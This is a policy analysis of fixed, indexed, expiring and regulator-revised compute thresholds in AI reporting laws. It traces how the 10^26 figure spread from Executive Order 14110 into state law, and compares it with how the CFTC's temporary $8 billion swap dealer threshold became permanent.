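# Fixed, indexed or time-limited compute thresholds in AI reporting rules

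## What reporting thresholds are and how they can change over time

A reporting threshold is a number above which a firm has a legal duty to report. Laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, mostly base the threshold on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Financial regulators have used thresholds for much longer and apply them to bank assets, trading volumes and the face amounts of derivatives. In both fields, the technology or the market keeps changing after the number is set. Lawmakers can leave the number fixed, tie it to a formula, give it an end date or let a regulator change it.

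### Why regulators use numbers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), written at the request of California's governor, defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value and applies more scrutiny to whoever exceeds that value. It gives examples from across US law. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from record-keeping duties under the Fair Labor Standards Act, and a bank with $250 billion or more in assets gets closer supervision from the Federal Reserve.

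The most obvious reason for a reporting threshold is to exempt firms that would struggle to comply and whose reports would be of little use to the regulator. Regulators also have limited staff. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) suggest that a threshold for AI models should capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced, partly because an authority can carefully evaluate only a limited number.

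Outsiders can also check whether a firm meets a numerical threshold, at least if the drafters choose the right quantity. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier AI rule in New York that let firms decide for themselves whether it covered them, which led to widespread "null compliance."

With a compute threshold, a firm can also know whether the rule will apply before it commits to a training run. The EU's AI Act relies on this. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the Act's recitals assume that a developer knows in advance that a model will cross the threshold, because training requires planning and allocating computing resources upfront; the developer then has two weeks to notify the authorities. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer can be sure a model will cross the threshold one to three weeks before the main training run begins. Developers could not know this early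 whether they would cross a threshold based on the number of users, because nobody knows that number until the product is released.

A drawback of thresholds is that they are somewhat crude. Risk varies continuously, but a threshold divides models into two groups, so two nearly identical models can fall on opposite sides of it.

### Training compute, with one calculation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, often called FLOP, for floating-point operations. It is a total and not a speed: Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled. For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

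operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, with two to run the model forwards and four to work out how to correct it. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a worked example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Multiplying 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) gives about 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

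That model is small by the standards of these laws. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk (*Article 51*, consolidated text, AI Act Service Desk). The main US threshold is 10^26 operations, which Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds in the statutes of California, New York and Illinois and in a draft federal bill. The model in the example would need about 130 times as much training compute to reach the EU threshold and 1,300 times as much to reach the US one.

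Training compute can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Erben and colleagues put the peak speed of an Nvidia H100 chip at close to 10^15 operations per second and typical utilisation at 20 to 60 percent. At 40 percent, a cluster of 100,000 such chips passes 10^26 operations in about 29 days. A data-centre operator could do this calculation without seeing any of the model, which makes training compute fairly easy for outsiders to verify.

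Sources differ on which compute should count toward a threshold. California's SB 53 counts later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications as well as the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) for counting only the large initial run, because fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute. That reason has since weakened. A year later, Erben and colleagues cited an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on the stages after the initial run.

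Reporting rules use training compute as a measurable proxy for dangerous capability. Heim and Koessler reason that more compute goes with lower loss (the model's error in predicting its data), a regularity known as a scaling law, and that lower loss tends to go with better performance on real tasks. A more capable model can in turn do more harm if someone misuses it or if it pursues the wrong objective. Each of these links is a correlation with exceptions, and they call compute a very crude proxy for risk.

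Training compute still became the preferred measure, mostly because the alternatives come too late or are hard to verify. A developer can run capability tests only once it has a model, and it can choose tests that make the model look more capable or, to stay under a threshold, less capable. Compute is hard to cut without making the model worse, at least with a given training method. It also rises with spending, so a high threshold exempts universities and most start-ups. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated the computing cost at about $7 million for a training run of 10^25 operations and $70 million for one of 10^26. Pistillo and colleagues list much the same advantages, as do Erben and colleagues, but Lennart Heim is an author of all three works, so their agreement should count for less than three independent opinions. Bommasani and colleagues are less supportive of training compute. They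 would not use it alone, and if lawmakers use it at all, they would limit it to an inexpensive first filter.

### Notional value, with one swap

The usual measure in derivatives markets is notional value, the face amount on which the parties to a contract calculate their payments. *Risk Transfer with Interest Rate Swaps* (Baker, Haynes and colleagues, 2020), a paper by economists at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the main US derivatives regulator, describes a ten-year swap between a pension fund and a dealer. The swap has a notional value of $100 million, which neither side ever pays to the other. The dealer pays the fund a fixed 3 percent of that amount each year, or $3 million, and the fund pays the dealer a short-term market rate on the same amount. If that rate is 2.5 percent, the fund receives a net $500,000 for the year.

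Notional value is also a proxy, and it is usually far larger than the money at risk. This is partly because it treats a three-month swap and a thirty-year swap as equals, although the longer one carries many times the interest-rate risk. Large firms also tend to hold swaps in both directions with the same counterparty, and the risks largely cancel out while the notional values add up. When Baker and colleagues corrected for both effects, the measured size of the US market for interest-rate swaps fell from $231 trillion to $13.9 trillion.

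Many derivatives rules nevertheless use notional value as their trigger, as ISDA, the industry's trade association, pointed out in *Uses of Notional Amount in Derivatives Regulation* (2018). ISDA's members have an interest in looser triggers, but the regulator's own economists make the same criticism of the measure, so it is hard to attribute the criticism to lobbying.

### Four ways to treat the number over time

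It helps to ask who has to act to change any given threshold and what its fallback value is (the threshold that applies if nobody acts in time).

A fixed threshold stays the same until the legislature amends the law. California's 10^26 threshold is fixed, but SB 53 requires regular reviews. By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the definition of a frontier model. If the Legislature does not act, the threshold stays at 10^26. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but amendments replaced that power with the annual report, according to a California Assembly analysis.

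An indexed threshold moves by a set formula, for example with inflation, the price of compute or the largest training run. If nobody acts, the threshold takes whatever value the formula gives, and stopping the changes requires a new law. Heim and Koessler sketch one version, a relative threshold set at the size of the largest training run to date or a tenth of it. Erben and colleagues add that the general trend in training compute might be a steadier basis than the largest run alone. Both versions need data on training compute, but Erben and colleagues report that few leading developers disclose how they allocate their compute. A careful drafter would therefore also specify what happens in a year with no reliable figure.

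An expiring threshold has a sunset, a date on which it lapses unless the legislature or agency that made the rule renews it. What happens next depends on how the rule was written. If the whole reporting duty lapses, there is no fallback value and nobody has to report. If the expiring number is only a phase-in level, a temporary threshold that applies before the intended one takes effect, then the intended threshold is the fallback value. If it is lower than the phase-in level, every firm between the two comes under the rule on the same day. The US threshold for swap dealers began as a phase-in level, but regulators extended it twice and then made it permanent.

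The remaining option is for the legislature to set an initial threshold and let a regulator change it without a new vote. The EU chose this option in Article 51 of its AI Act, which requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this by delegated act, a measure that changes details of an EU law under powers the law itself grants. Pinsent Masons rightly calls this a statutory duty, but the article sets no deadline. The threshold stays in force until the Commission changes it, and in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026 it was still the original 10^25. California came close to a similar arrangement in 2024 with SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. Committee amendments described in a separate California Assembly analysis would have let a new state body update the definition of a covered model from 2027.

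These approaches can be combined. Heim and Koessler think even an automatic formula should let a regulator intervene, and Erben and colleagues would combine one with reviews twice a year. In practice, a threshold that a regulator can revise but never does works the same way as a fixed one.

### One invented threshold over five years

The table gives the threshold in units of 10^26 operations. It assumes that a law takes effect with a threshold of 10^26 operations, when the largest training run uses 10^27. It also assumes that two trends Heim and Koessler reported in 2024 continue: training compute grows fourfold a year, and the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. Any sunset takes effect after three and a half years. Any regulator is due to review the threshold every two years, but triples it at the first review and never carries out the second.

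| Treatment | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Indexed to the price of compute | 1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
| Indexed at a tenth of the largest run | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Expiring, with no fallback value | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | none | none |
| Expiring, with a fallback value of 10^25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
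| Revised by a regulator | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose a developer trains a model with 4 × 10^26 operations in year five. The run is above the fixed threshold, the regulator's threshold and the one that fell back to 10^25. It falls below both indexed thresholds, and the lapsed rule no longer has a threshold. If a run at the original threshold cost $70 million at the start, the same run costs about $13 million by year five, and this developer has spent roughly $54 million. The fixed threshold therefore now covers firms with smaller budgets, although nobody has changed it, while the price-indexed threshold still corresponds to a $70 million run.

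The thresholds in the two indexed rows end up almost 200 times apart, so the effect of indexing depends heavily on which index the drafters choose. (The steeper row is a calculation rather than a forecast, since it implies that the largest training run would cost around $130 billion.) An index can also lower the threshold. Algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability that a given amount of training compute yields, has been rising, so a drafter who wants to hold capability constant would lower the threshold to match. If the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 by year five. Cheaper chips are not a reason to lower it because, as Heim and Koessler point out, they change who can afford to cross the threshold but not the risk from a model trained with that much compute.

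### Reporting, registration and licensing

How much a badly placed line costs depends on what happens to a firm that crosses it.

Under a reporting duty, a firm must disclose certain information but can otherwise carry on. Most of SB 53 fits this description. A developer above the threshold of 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If it also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, it must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. None of this requires anyone's permission. A threshold that is too low produces paperwork, some of it pointless. The harm is harder to see when the threshold is too high, because the regulator never hears about the models that would show it is wrong.

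Registration puts a firm on an official list and subjects it to ongoing obligations while it is registered. Swap dealers are the most relevant example here. According to the CFTC's *Explanatory Notes*, the agency's weekly swaps data divide the entire market into firms registered as dealers or major participants and "Others". A firm just over a registration threshold has a reason to trade less and get back under it, while a firm that only has to file one more form has little reason to do so.

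A licence goes further still, since the firm may not act until an authority agrees. The Clean Air Act has a permit programme of this type, with a threshold of 100 tons a year of a regulated pollutant for chemical plants and certain other facilities, and 250 tons for all others. A licensing threshold that is too low delays or prevents harmless projects, while one that is too high may let something dangerous go ahead without review.

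Heim and Koessler conclude that, other things equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold, and that a crude proxy should trigger only light, reversible duties. Current AI laws don't fully follow this. The EU's threshold is a tenth of the American one, yet it brings heavier duties, including model evaluations, risk mitigation and cybersecurity as well as notification. Heim and Koessler still judge the European scheme broadly sound, because its detailed codes can vary what each developer must do and because the threshold only creates a presumption. A developer over 10^25 can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and if it succeeds, the extra duties no longer apply, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

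## How a temporary $8 billion threshold for swap dealers became permanent

The US threshold for swap dealers is an example of a number that a regulator set for a few years and ended up keeping. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires swap dealers to register with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). A swap dealer is roughly a firm that makes a market in swaps or regularly offers them to customers, rather than one that uses them to hedge its own risks. Registered dealers must run risk-management programmes, meet margin requirements, keep daily trading records and follow rules on treating customers. The Act also requires the CFTC to exempt any firm whose dealing is "de minimis", or too small to matter, but lets the agency set the limit.

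### Three numbers in two years

In December 2010 the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), its counterpart for securities markets, proposed to exempt a firm if its dealing over the previous 12 months came to no more than $100 million in notional value. They reasoned that a small swap had a notional value of $5 million or less, so the limit left room for 20 of them. The firm also couldn't exceed 20 swaps or 15 counterparties (the customers or firms on the other side). The agencies admitted that it was hard to turn "too small to matter" into objective criteria, and they asked for better ideas. They also asked whether a formula should adjust the threshold automatically as the market or the typical contract grew.

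Most of the firms that replied thought $100 million was far too low. The Coalition of Physical Energy Companies suggested 0.001 percent of the US swap market, or about $3 billion by its estimate. When the CFTC and the SEC issued the final rule in May 2012, they adopted $3 billion and said the ratio had merit. They could check it only roughly, because their best source, a quarterly report on derivatives held by US banks, left out non-banks and included many contracts that weren't swaps. The report showed $221.1 trillion in swaps and credit derivatives, and $333.1 trillion in all derivatives. For those totals, 0.001 percent is $2.2 billion and $3.3 billion.

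The agencies worked out the threshold as a share of the market and then wrote it into the rule as a fixed dollar amount. Several commenters, including electricity companies, had asked for the threshold to be adjusted for inflation or market size, but the rule provided for neither.

For the first few years the rule applied a higher phase-in level of $8 billion. The agencies wanted to give firms time to adjust and to concentrate on the largest dealers first. They also expected to know much more soon, because Dodd-Frank required firms to report their swaps to new databases called swap data repositories. Their discussion of the phase-in contains no calculation for the $8 billion. It only expresses the view that this level would still cover the firms responsible for "the vast majority of dealing activity". (For swaps with public bodies and pension plans, the limit was $25 million from the start,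 and it has not moved since.)

A firm that dealt only in $100 million swaps, like the pension fund's in the earlier example, could have entered into one a year under the 2010 proposal, 30 under the $3 billion threshold and 80 under the phase-in level.

### The power to move the end date

The 2012 rule gave CFTC staff 30 months from the first arrival of repository data to publish a report on the threshold. Nine months after the report, the Commission could issue an order setting an end date for the phase-in, or it could propose a different threshold and also set an end date by order. If it did neither, the phase-in would end five years after the first data arrived, on December 31, 2017, and the threshold would drop to $3 billion.

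The agencies called the five-year limit a "finality provision" and wrote that the phase-in would end by then. In practice the limit was only a default, because the Commission could set the end date by order and chose later dates. Compliance Week, a trade publication, had described the provision that way in 2012, reporting that the threshold would fall automatically unless the CFTC acted first.

It was much easier for the Commission to postpone the drop to $3 billion than to change that figure. It could keep the threshold at $8 billion for another year by issuing an order, but changing the $3 billion figure required it to publish a proposal, collect comments and adopt a final rule.

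The CFTC could keep postponing the drop from $8 billion to $3 billion, but each time it had to say so publicly and give a reason, or the lower threshold would have taken effect. California's Legislature, by contrast, can keep the threshold in SB 53 by doing nothing.

The deadline was in practice about a year earlier than the written one, because firms count their dealing over the preceding 12 months. If the threshold had dropped on December 31, 2017, swaps from January 2017 onwards would have counted toward the lower threshold. This probably explains why the Commission issued both extensions and the final rule in October or November, about 14 months before the end date each one replaced.

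### Two staff reports and two extensions

CFTC staff published a preliminary report in November 2015, a few months later than the timetable implied, and a final one in August 2016. The CFTC's *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018), the rule that eventually settled the threshold, summarises both. In the year to March 2016, about 96 percent of the transactions staff analysed had a registered dealer on at least one side. However, staff could calculate notional values only for interest rate swaps and credit default swaps, and the data on other types of swap were still poor.

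In December 2015, a month after the preliminary report and before the final one, Congress used the explanatory statement for the annual spending act to tell the Commission to set the threshold at $8 billion or more within 60 days. The Commission let that deadline pass. In October 2016 it extended the phase-in to December 31, 2018, saying it needed more information.

A year later the CFTC moved the date again, to December 31, 2019. The CFTC (2017) said the extra year would let staff finish the data analysis, which would help the Commission "assess appropriate amendments" to the rule. That wording suggests the Commission expected to change the rule before the analysis was complete. In a speech the following month, posted by the financial education body IFM, Commissioner Brian Quintenz defended both delays. He said a fall to $3 billion would create a "black hole" that sucked in community banks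 and companies that posed no systemic risk.

In June 2018 the Commission proposed making the $8 billion threshold permanent, along with several changes to which swaps count toward it. After receiving 43 comment letters, it adopted the threshold in November by a 5–0 vote and left the other changes for later. The final rule also deleted the paragraph on the phase-in and the staff report, which no longer applied. The threshold has therefore had no end date or scheduled review since then.

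### What a $3 billion threshold would have added

For the 2018 rule, CFTC staff analysed repository data for all of 2017, covering $221.1 trillion in notional value, about 4.4 million transactions and 39,107 counterparties. About 98 percent of transactions had a registered dealer on at least one side. The share was above 99 percent for interest rate, credit, currency and equity swaps, whether staff counted transactions or notional value, but 86 percent for swaps on physical commodities such as gas, power and grain. About one counterparty in six did not trade with any registered dealer.

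Staff then estimated how much of the market would have involved a dealer at each threshold:

| Involving at least one likely dealer | At $8 billion | At $3 billion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notional value | $221,020 billion (99.95%) | $221,039 billion (99.96%) | $19 billion |
| Transactions | 3,795,330 (99.77%) | 3,797,734 (99.83%) | 2,404 |
| Counterparties | 30,879 (88.80%) | 31,559 (90.75%) | 680 |

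On these figures, the lower threshold would have added 0.01% of the market by notional value. The estimates involve a good deal of guesswork because firms do not have to report why they enter into a swap, so staff could not separate dealing from hedging directly. Instead, they excluded funds, insurers and most commercial companies, and treated a remaining firm as a likely dealer if its swaps exceeded the threshold and it had at least ten counterparties. They also left out commodity swaps because they had no usable notional values for them.

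The measure also makes the higher threshold look somewhat better than it is, because a swap counts as covered if either side is a registered dealer. Suppose a regional bank arranges $4 billion of swaps a year for local businesses and hedges all of them with a large registered dealer. Half of the bank's swaps then count as covered, although none of its customers has a registered dealer on the other side. This matters more for customer protection than for systemic risk, much of which is addressed by the large dealer's obligations. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, made the related argument that percentages are a poor guide to the absolute amount of unregulated dealing, and that protecting 680 more customers was more than the "limited" benefit the Commission described.

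A bigger problem is that the data don't support $8 billion over other thresholds. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz noted that raising the threshold would also have had almost no effect on coverage until it was much higher. The American Bankers Association thought the loss of coverage at $20 billion would be trivial, and the Japanese Bankers Association said that coverage by notional value would be almost the same at $100 billion. Swap dealing is so concentrated in the largest firms that nearly any threshold in this range would give similar coverage.

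The Commission's original method would have produced a lower threshold. By coincidence, the total for 2017 matches the figure for banks that the agencies used in 2012, so 0.001 percent of it is again $2.2 billion, and $8 billion is nearly four times that. Better data on the size of the market therefore gave no reason to raise the number. In 2018 the Commission asked how much activity a lower threshold would add, rather than what share of the market was negligible, as the agencies had asked in 2012. The newer question is arguably better because it looks at what regulation would achieve, but it also favours keeping the existing threshold, since a small difference in coverage is a reason not to move in either direction.

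### Industry pressure or new evidence

This history can be read as a case of the Commission learning from evidence. The agencies said in the 2012 rule that better data might change the threshold, and the Commission then collected the data and published its analysis for comment. The agencies had also worried in 2012 that a generous threshold would let the unregistered part of the market grow. There is no sign that it did. Transactions with a registered dealer made up 96 percent of the total in the 2016 report and 98 percent in the 2017 data, although staff had refined their methods in between.

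The 2018 votes also support this reading. Berkovitz and Rostin Behnam, the Commission's two Democratic members, opposed other parts of the June proposal. Behnam could not support the proposal as a whole but backed the final rule because it was limited to the threshold. Berkovitz called the 98 percent figure "highly significant" and based his vote largely on how little difference a $3 billion threshold would make. Americans for Financial Reform, which wanted a lower threshold for commodity swaps, agreed that the improved data strengthened the case for $8 billion in some financial markets.

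The other reading is that the threshold rose under pressure from the industry. By far the largest increase, from $100 million to $8 billion, came in 2012, before any repository data existed, and the energy companies supplied the ratio behind the $3 billion figure. Congress asked for $8 billion before the final staff report. At least 28 of the 43 letters in 2018 opposed a drop to $3 billion or supported $8 billion, and 11 of those asked the Commission to consider a higher threshold. Only Better Markets and a group of six senators asked it to let the threshold fall.

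The lopsided response fits how the CFTC and the SEC had described the costs and benefits of registration in 2012. Many of the costs arrive quickly and fall on particular firms, while the benefits build up over years, are spread across the whole market and are hard to measure. Firms facing the costs therefore have a strong reason to submit comments. SVB Financial, a bank, put the costs at $8 million to $10 million at the start and $2 million a year after that. Some supporters of the $8 billion threshold were not would-be dealers, including associations of farm cooperatives and public power utilities, which were concerned that companies hedging their own risks would have fewer firms to trade with.

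Each reading fits some of the commissioners' statements. Quintenz called the planned reduction "ill-conceived" and described notional value as a meaningless measure of risk, an objection that did not depend on the coverage figures. Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo's statement is mostly about giving the market certainty, an argument that would apply to any threshold that had been in place for six years. Berkovitz also mentioned stability, but different data could have changed his conclusion.

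For financial swaps, learning seems the better explanation of why the Commission didn't lower the threshold to $3 billion. That explanation is much less convincing for commodity swaps. Coverage there was 86 percent, the Commission had no notional values to analyse, and by Americans for Financial Reform's count, roughly half of the firms with ten or more counterparties were unregistered. The Commission thought lower coverage was acceptable because of the market's special characteristics, and it worried that smaller dealers would leave. In statements accompanying their votes, Behnam and Berkovitz both asked for more work on the commodity data. The Commission made the threshold permanent for commodity swaps without the evidence that the phase-in was supposed to produce.

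Neither reading explains why the threshold was set at $8 billion instead of $5 billion or $20 billion. The obvious explanation is that firms were already used to it. Frost Bank, for example, valued the 12-month counting period partly because it lets a firm cut back its dealing in time to avoid registering by accident. Quintenz had heard from smaller firms that they would need far more than $8 billion of dealing to cover the cost of registration, and he inferred that the threshold was holding their business down. If he was right, the threshold had already affected the amount of dealing recorded in the 2017 data. A firm that stops at $7 billion to avoid registration looks the same in that data as one whose customers only want $7 billion of swaps.

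### How a temporary number hardens, and the SEC's version

The CFTC's experience suggests how a temporary threshold becomes permanent. A regulator has to choose a number before it has good data, so it makes the number temporary and promises a study. During the study, firms build their systems and plan their business around that number. As the deadline approaches, the regulator isn't ready to decide, and it extends the deadline because returning to the original threshold might mean changing the rule twice in a short time. By the time it decides, the temporary number is the status quo, and anyone who prefers the original has to show that a change is worth the disruption. Each step is reasonable on its own, which is probably why the outcome is so hard to avoid.

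The SEC has since gone through most of the same steps with security-based swaps, which are mainly swaps on the debt or shares of a single company. Its 2012 rule set dealer thresholds of $3 billion for credit default swaps and $150 million for other types, with phase-in levels of $8 billion and $400 million. The phase-in period started much later because it depended on when the SEC began to collect data. In 2022 the SEC confirmed that data collection had begun on November 8, 2021, and that the phase-in would end on November 8, 2026 unless it acted first.

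| Step | CFTC: swaps | SEC: security-based swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sets intended thresholds | 2012: $3 billion | 2012: $3 billion and $150 million |
| Sets phase-in levels | 2012: $8 billion | 2012: $8 billion and $400 million |
| Publishes staff report | November 2015 and August 2016 | May 2026 |
| Original end of phase-in | December 31, 2017 | November 8, 2026 |
| Postpones the drop | To the end of 2018, then of 2019 | To May 8, 2028 |
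| Decides on a permanent threshold | November 2018: $8 billion | Not yet |

The staff report was due by November 2024 but did not appear. Firms count the preceding 12 months here too, so they needed to know by November 2025 which threshold to plan for. On October 29, 2025, SEC Chair Paul Atkins said that staff would evaluate "whether relief from the phase-in termination date would be necessary or appropriate", according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Clarifies Phase-In Timeline for Swap Dealer Thresholds*. In the meantime, JD Supra's *SBSD De Minimis Threshold Phase-In* advised unregistered firms to calculate their exposure under both sets of thresholds.

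The SEC granted the relief on January 9, 2026, in its *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026). It used its general power to grant exemptions under the Securities Exchange Act because its rule allows it to reset the end date, as the CFTC had done, only nine months after the staff report. Until May 8, 2028, a firm above the lower thresholds but within the phase-in levels does not count as a dealer. The SEC explained that without the exemption, firms might prepare for registration and then find that it had decided on higher thresholds. It also cited the risk of several changes in quick succession.

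Under the 2012 rule, the thresholds would fall if the SEC did not act in time, which gave everyone who preferred the higher levels a reason to want the study finished. But the study was delayed, and the delay became the SEC's main reason for preventing the fall. A fallback value gives little protection against delay if the regulator can use another legal power to suspend it.

The SEC published the staff report in May 2026 and asked for comments. According to the notice in the Federal Register (2026), the SEC may still propose different thresholds. Starting nine months after publication, it can also end the phase-in through the rule's own procedure. In July, ISDA (2026) announced that it and SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, had recommended keeping the current levels. FindKnowDo's *ISDA and SIFMA Urge SEC Not to Lower Security-Based Swap Dealer Thresholds* reports that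 they asked the SEC to make those levels permanent.

In their letter, *Staff Report on the Definitions of Security-Based Swap Dealer*, SIFMA and ISDA mainly argue that the existing thresholds already cover almost everything, the same argument that prevailed at the CFTC. According to the SEC staff figures they cite, registered dealers accounted for $2.8 trillion of the $3 trillion in potential dealing in credit default swaps, or 94 percent, and unregistered firms for $190 billion. This measure attributes dealing to the firm that does it, so it avoids the problem of counting a swap as covered because one side is registered. It also leaves more uncovered than the CFTC's 99.95 percent figure, although the two describe different markets.

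### Changing what counts instead of the number

The CFTC's threshold was still $8 billion in December 2025, when its staff announced a three-month pilot under which an unregistered firm could leave certain energy swaps out of its total. The pilot covers swaps with companies that produce, process, trade or use the energy commodity and enter into the swap solely for that business. According to the law firm Cadwalader's memo *CFTC Energy End-User Swaps Pilot Program Reflects Renewed Reassessment* (2026), the Edison Electric Institute, which represents US electric companies, had requested the change. The Institute argued that rising energy prices can push a firm over $8 billion even if it does no more dealing than before.

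The institute had raised a similar problem in 2018, when it and another association asked the CFTC to adjust the threshold every year in line with consumer prices. The Commission kept a fixed sum, partly because it thought regular changes would make it harder for firms to plan their dealing. The pilot gave energy dealers some of the relief that indexing would have given them, without changing the threshold.

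Berkovitz had warned about this route in 2018. He thought the CFTC could decide alone how much dealing triggers registration, but needed a joint rule with the SEC to decide which swaps count as dealing. He estimated that the exclusions the Commission was then considering would together remove more than half of the notional value traded. The 2025 pilot was far narrower, and staff only promised not to recommend enforcement, which does not bind the Commission. Firms that used the pilot had to submit monthly data so that staff could judge whether the exclusion should last.

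## How an interim figure of 10^26 operations became the standard in US AI law

The threshold of 10^26 operations in US AI law also began as a stopgap. President Biden introduced it in Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, to apply until the Commerce Department worked out its own definition. Commerce never finished that work, and the order lasted less than 15 months. Even so, by December 2026 three states had the number in law, and the most prominent frontier AI bill in Congress included it.

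### The interim clause

The order applied to what it called dual-use foundation models, meaning broadly capable models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. Companies developing or intending to develop such models had to tell the government about their training plans and how they protected the model's weights (its trained parameters) from theft. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something dangerous.

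Section 4.2(b) (Federal Register, 2023) left Commerce to define which models and computing clusters these duties covered, and to update the definition regularly. "Until such technical conditions are defined," the duties applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

The clause also set a threshold of 10^23 operations, a thousand times lower, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA or proteins. Owners of computing clusters had to report any set of machines in a single data centre that was connected by a network running at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second.

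The cluster threshold equals the peak speed of the 100,000 Nvidia chips in the earlier example. A cluster just large enough to report could train a model at the main threshold in about a month, so the drafters may have worked out the two figures together. About 100 of the same chips could reach the much lower biological threshold in the same time.

The order also used 10^26 in a planned rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers that trained models with dangerous cyber capabilities. Until Commerce decided which models had those capabilities, the rule was to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster of reportable size.

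Section 4.2(b) gave Commerce no deadline for its definition. If the department did nothing, the interim threshold simply stayed in force.

### Why 10^26

Little is known about why the drafters chose this number, because the clause doesn't explain it. The best clue is that no public model had crossed it at the time. Outside estimates put GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 operations, or a fifth of the threshold. Almost a year later, Commerce still wrote in the Federal Register (2024) that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use."

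The drafters probably wanted reports on the next generation of models but not on existing ones. This would suit a reporting duty that covered planned training as well as finished models. If they also wanted a power of ten, they had little choice but 10^26, because 10^25 would have included GPT-4 and 10^27 was about 50 times GPT-4's estimated total.

On this reading, 10^26 operations was roughly the upper limit of the compute developers had used to train models by late 2023. It was not an estimate of the compute at which a model becomes dangerous, and the clause does not present it as one.

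### The Commerce Department's proposal

In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a lasting version of the reporting rule. Each quarter, a company would have to notify BIS of any training run above 10^26 operations that it planned for the next six months. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. A company with nothing more to report would have to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop filing.

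BIS estimated that the rule would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year. It also estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The range is surprisingly wide, since BIS had sent a mandatory survey to the likely developers in January 2024. BIS may have been deliberately vague because the survey answers were confidential.

The proposal changed many details around the main threshold. For clusters, BIS tripled the network speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second and no longer required the machines to be in a single data centre. It put biological models into a separate survey. It also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. Without that rule, a company could have counted the pair as one and halved its total.

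BIS kept the 10^26 figure and gave no calculation to support it, though it asked for comments. If the rule had become final, the interim figure would have become the official definition. The CFTC similarly made its phase-in level for swap dealers official in 2018, but only after years of data collection and two staff reports.

BIS expected the 10^26 threshold to change eventually. It predicted that more companies would cross the threshold as the technology advanced, but said its updates "may limit the number of additional impacted entities." An update would do this only if it raised the threshold.

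### Two federal rules disappear

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, before BIS had issued a final rule. Within days, he issued a second order directing agencies to suspend, revise or rescind any action under the old order that conflicted with the new administration's policy, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal database. The reporting duty and its threshold depended on Biden's order, so both ended with it.

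Another federal use of the number was even shorter-lived. In the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued an export-control rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It required a licence to export the unpublished weights of a model trained with at least 10^26 operations. Companies were due to comply from May 2025, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

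Biden's order required developers above 10^26 operations to submit information. The export rule used the same number but required them to get permission, which is a much heavier duty. Heim and Koessler advise setting a higher threshold for stricter duties, which would have meant a different number for at least one of the two rules.

By the middle of 2025, no federal rule in force used 10^26, but legislators had already started to copy it. In Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* used 10^26 operations to define the models it covered, and it would have required Commerce to recommend changes at least every two years. Another bill in the same Congress borrowed the order's cluster figure of 10^20 operations per second to define a data centre. California's vetoed SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act also used 10^26, in both cases with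 a minimum training cost.

### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first state to enact the threshold, when the governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025. The act, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations," the same phrase used in Biden's order.

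California's SB 53 omits the order's companion figures. It covers only models trained on broad data and designed for general use, which would exclude most models trained mainly on biological sequences, and it has no separate duty to report a computing cluster. It also omits the word "until", which made the order's threshold interim. The threshold in SB 53 is part of the definition, although the state must review it every year.

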